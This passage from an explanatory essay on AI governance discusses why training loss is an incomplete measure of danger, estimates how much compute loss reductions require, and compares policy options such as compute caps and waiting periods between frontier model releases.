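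Loss is also an incomplete measure of danger. Reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss, as Pachocki acknowledges, so a limit on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Developers also use different test data, but Microsoft has shown that they can use the same set. It ran its own base model on OpenAI's test set, where the model scored 0.819, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026). A drawback of publishing such figures is that it shows competitors where OpenAI stands and may encourage them to catch up.

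No one knows the floor for this test set either, which makes it hard to say when a model will reach the limit. Suppose the exponent b is 0.18, as in the re-estimated Chinchilla law, and a developer wants to reduce the loss from 0.76 to 0.70. With a floor of 0.5, this takes 4.3 times as much effective compute, or about six and a half months at 15-fold yearly growth. With a floor of 0.6, it takes 13.6 times as much and nearly a year.

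Governments could limit growth before anyone has identified a dangerous ability by capping the compute used to train any one model and raising the cap slowly. If they let training compute double each year while algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 15-fold. But if AI-assisted research doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, algorithms would improve ninefold a year and effective compute would grow 18-fold, faster than before the cap.

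Regulators could instead limit growth in a measure of ability, such as the ECI, which would capture gains from better algorithms, but they would have to wait months to confirm that the growth rate had changed. Amodei's waiting period avoids that delay because it would apply to every frontier model that is much more capable than its predecessors. If AI has cut the time between model generations from six months to three, a 90-day wait in which all capabilities research stopped would restore the full six months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would restore about two weeks. In practice, either rule would restore less because researchers could keep using the previous model.
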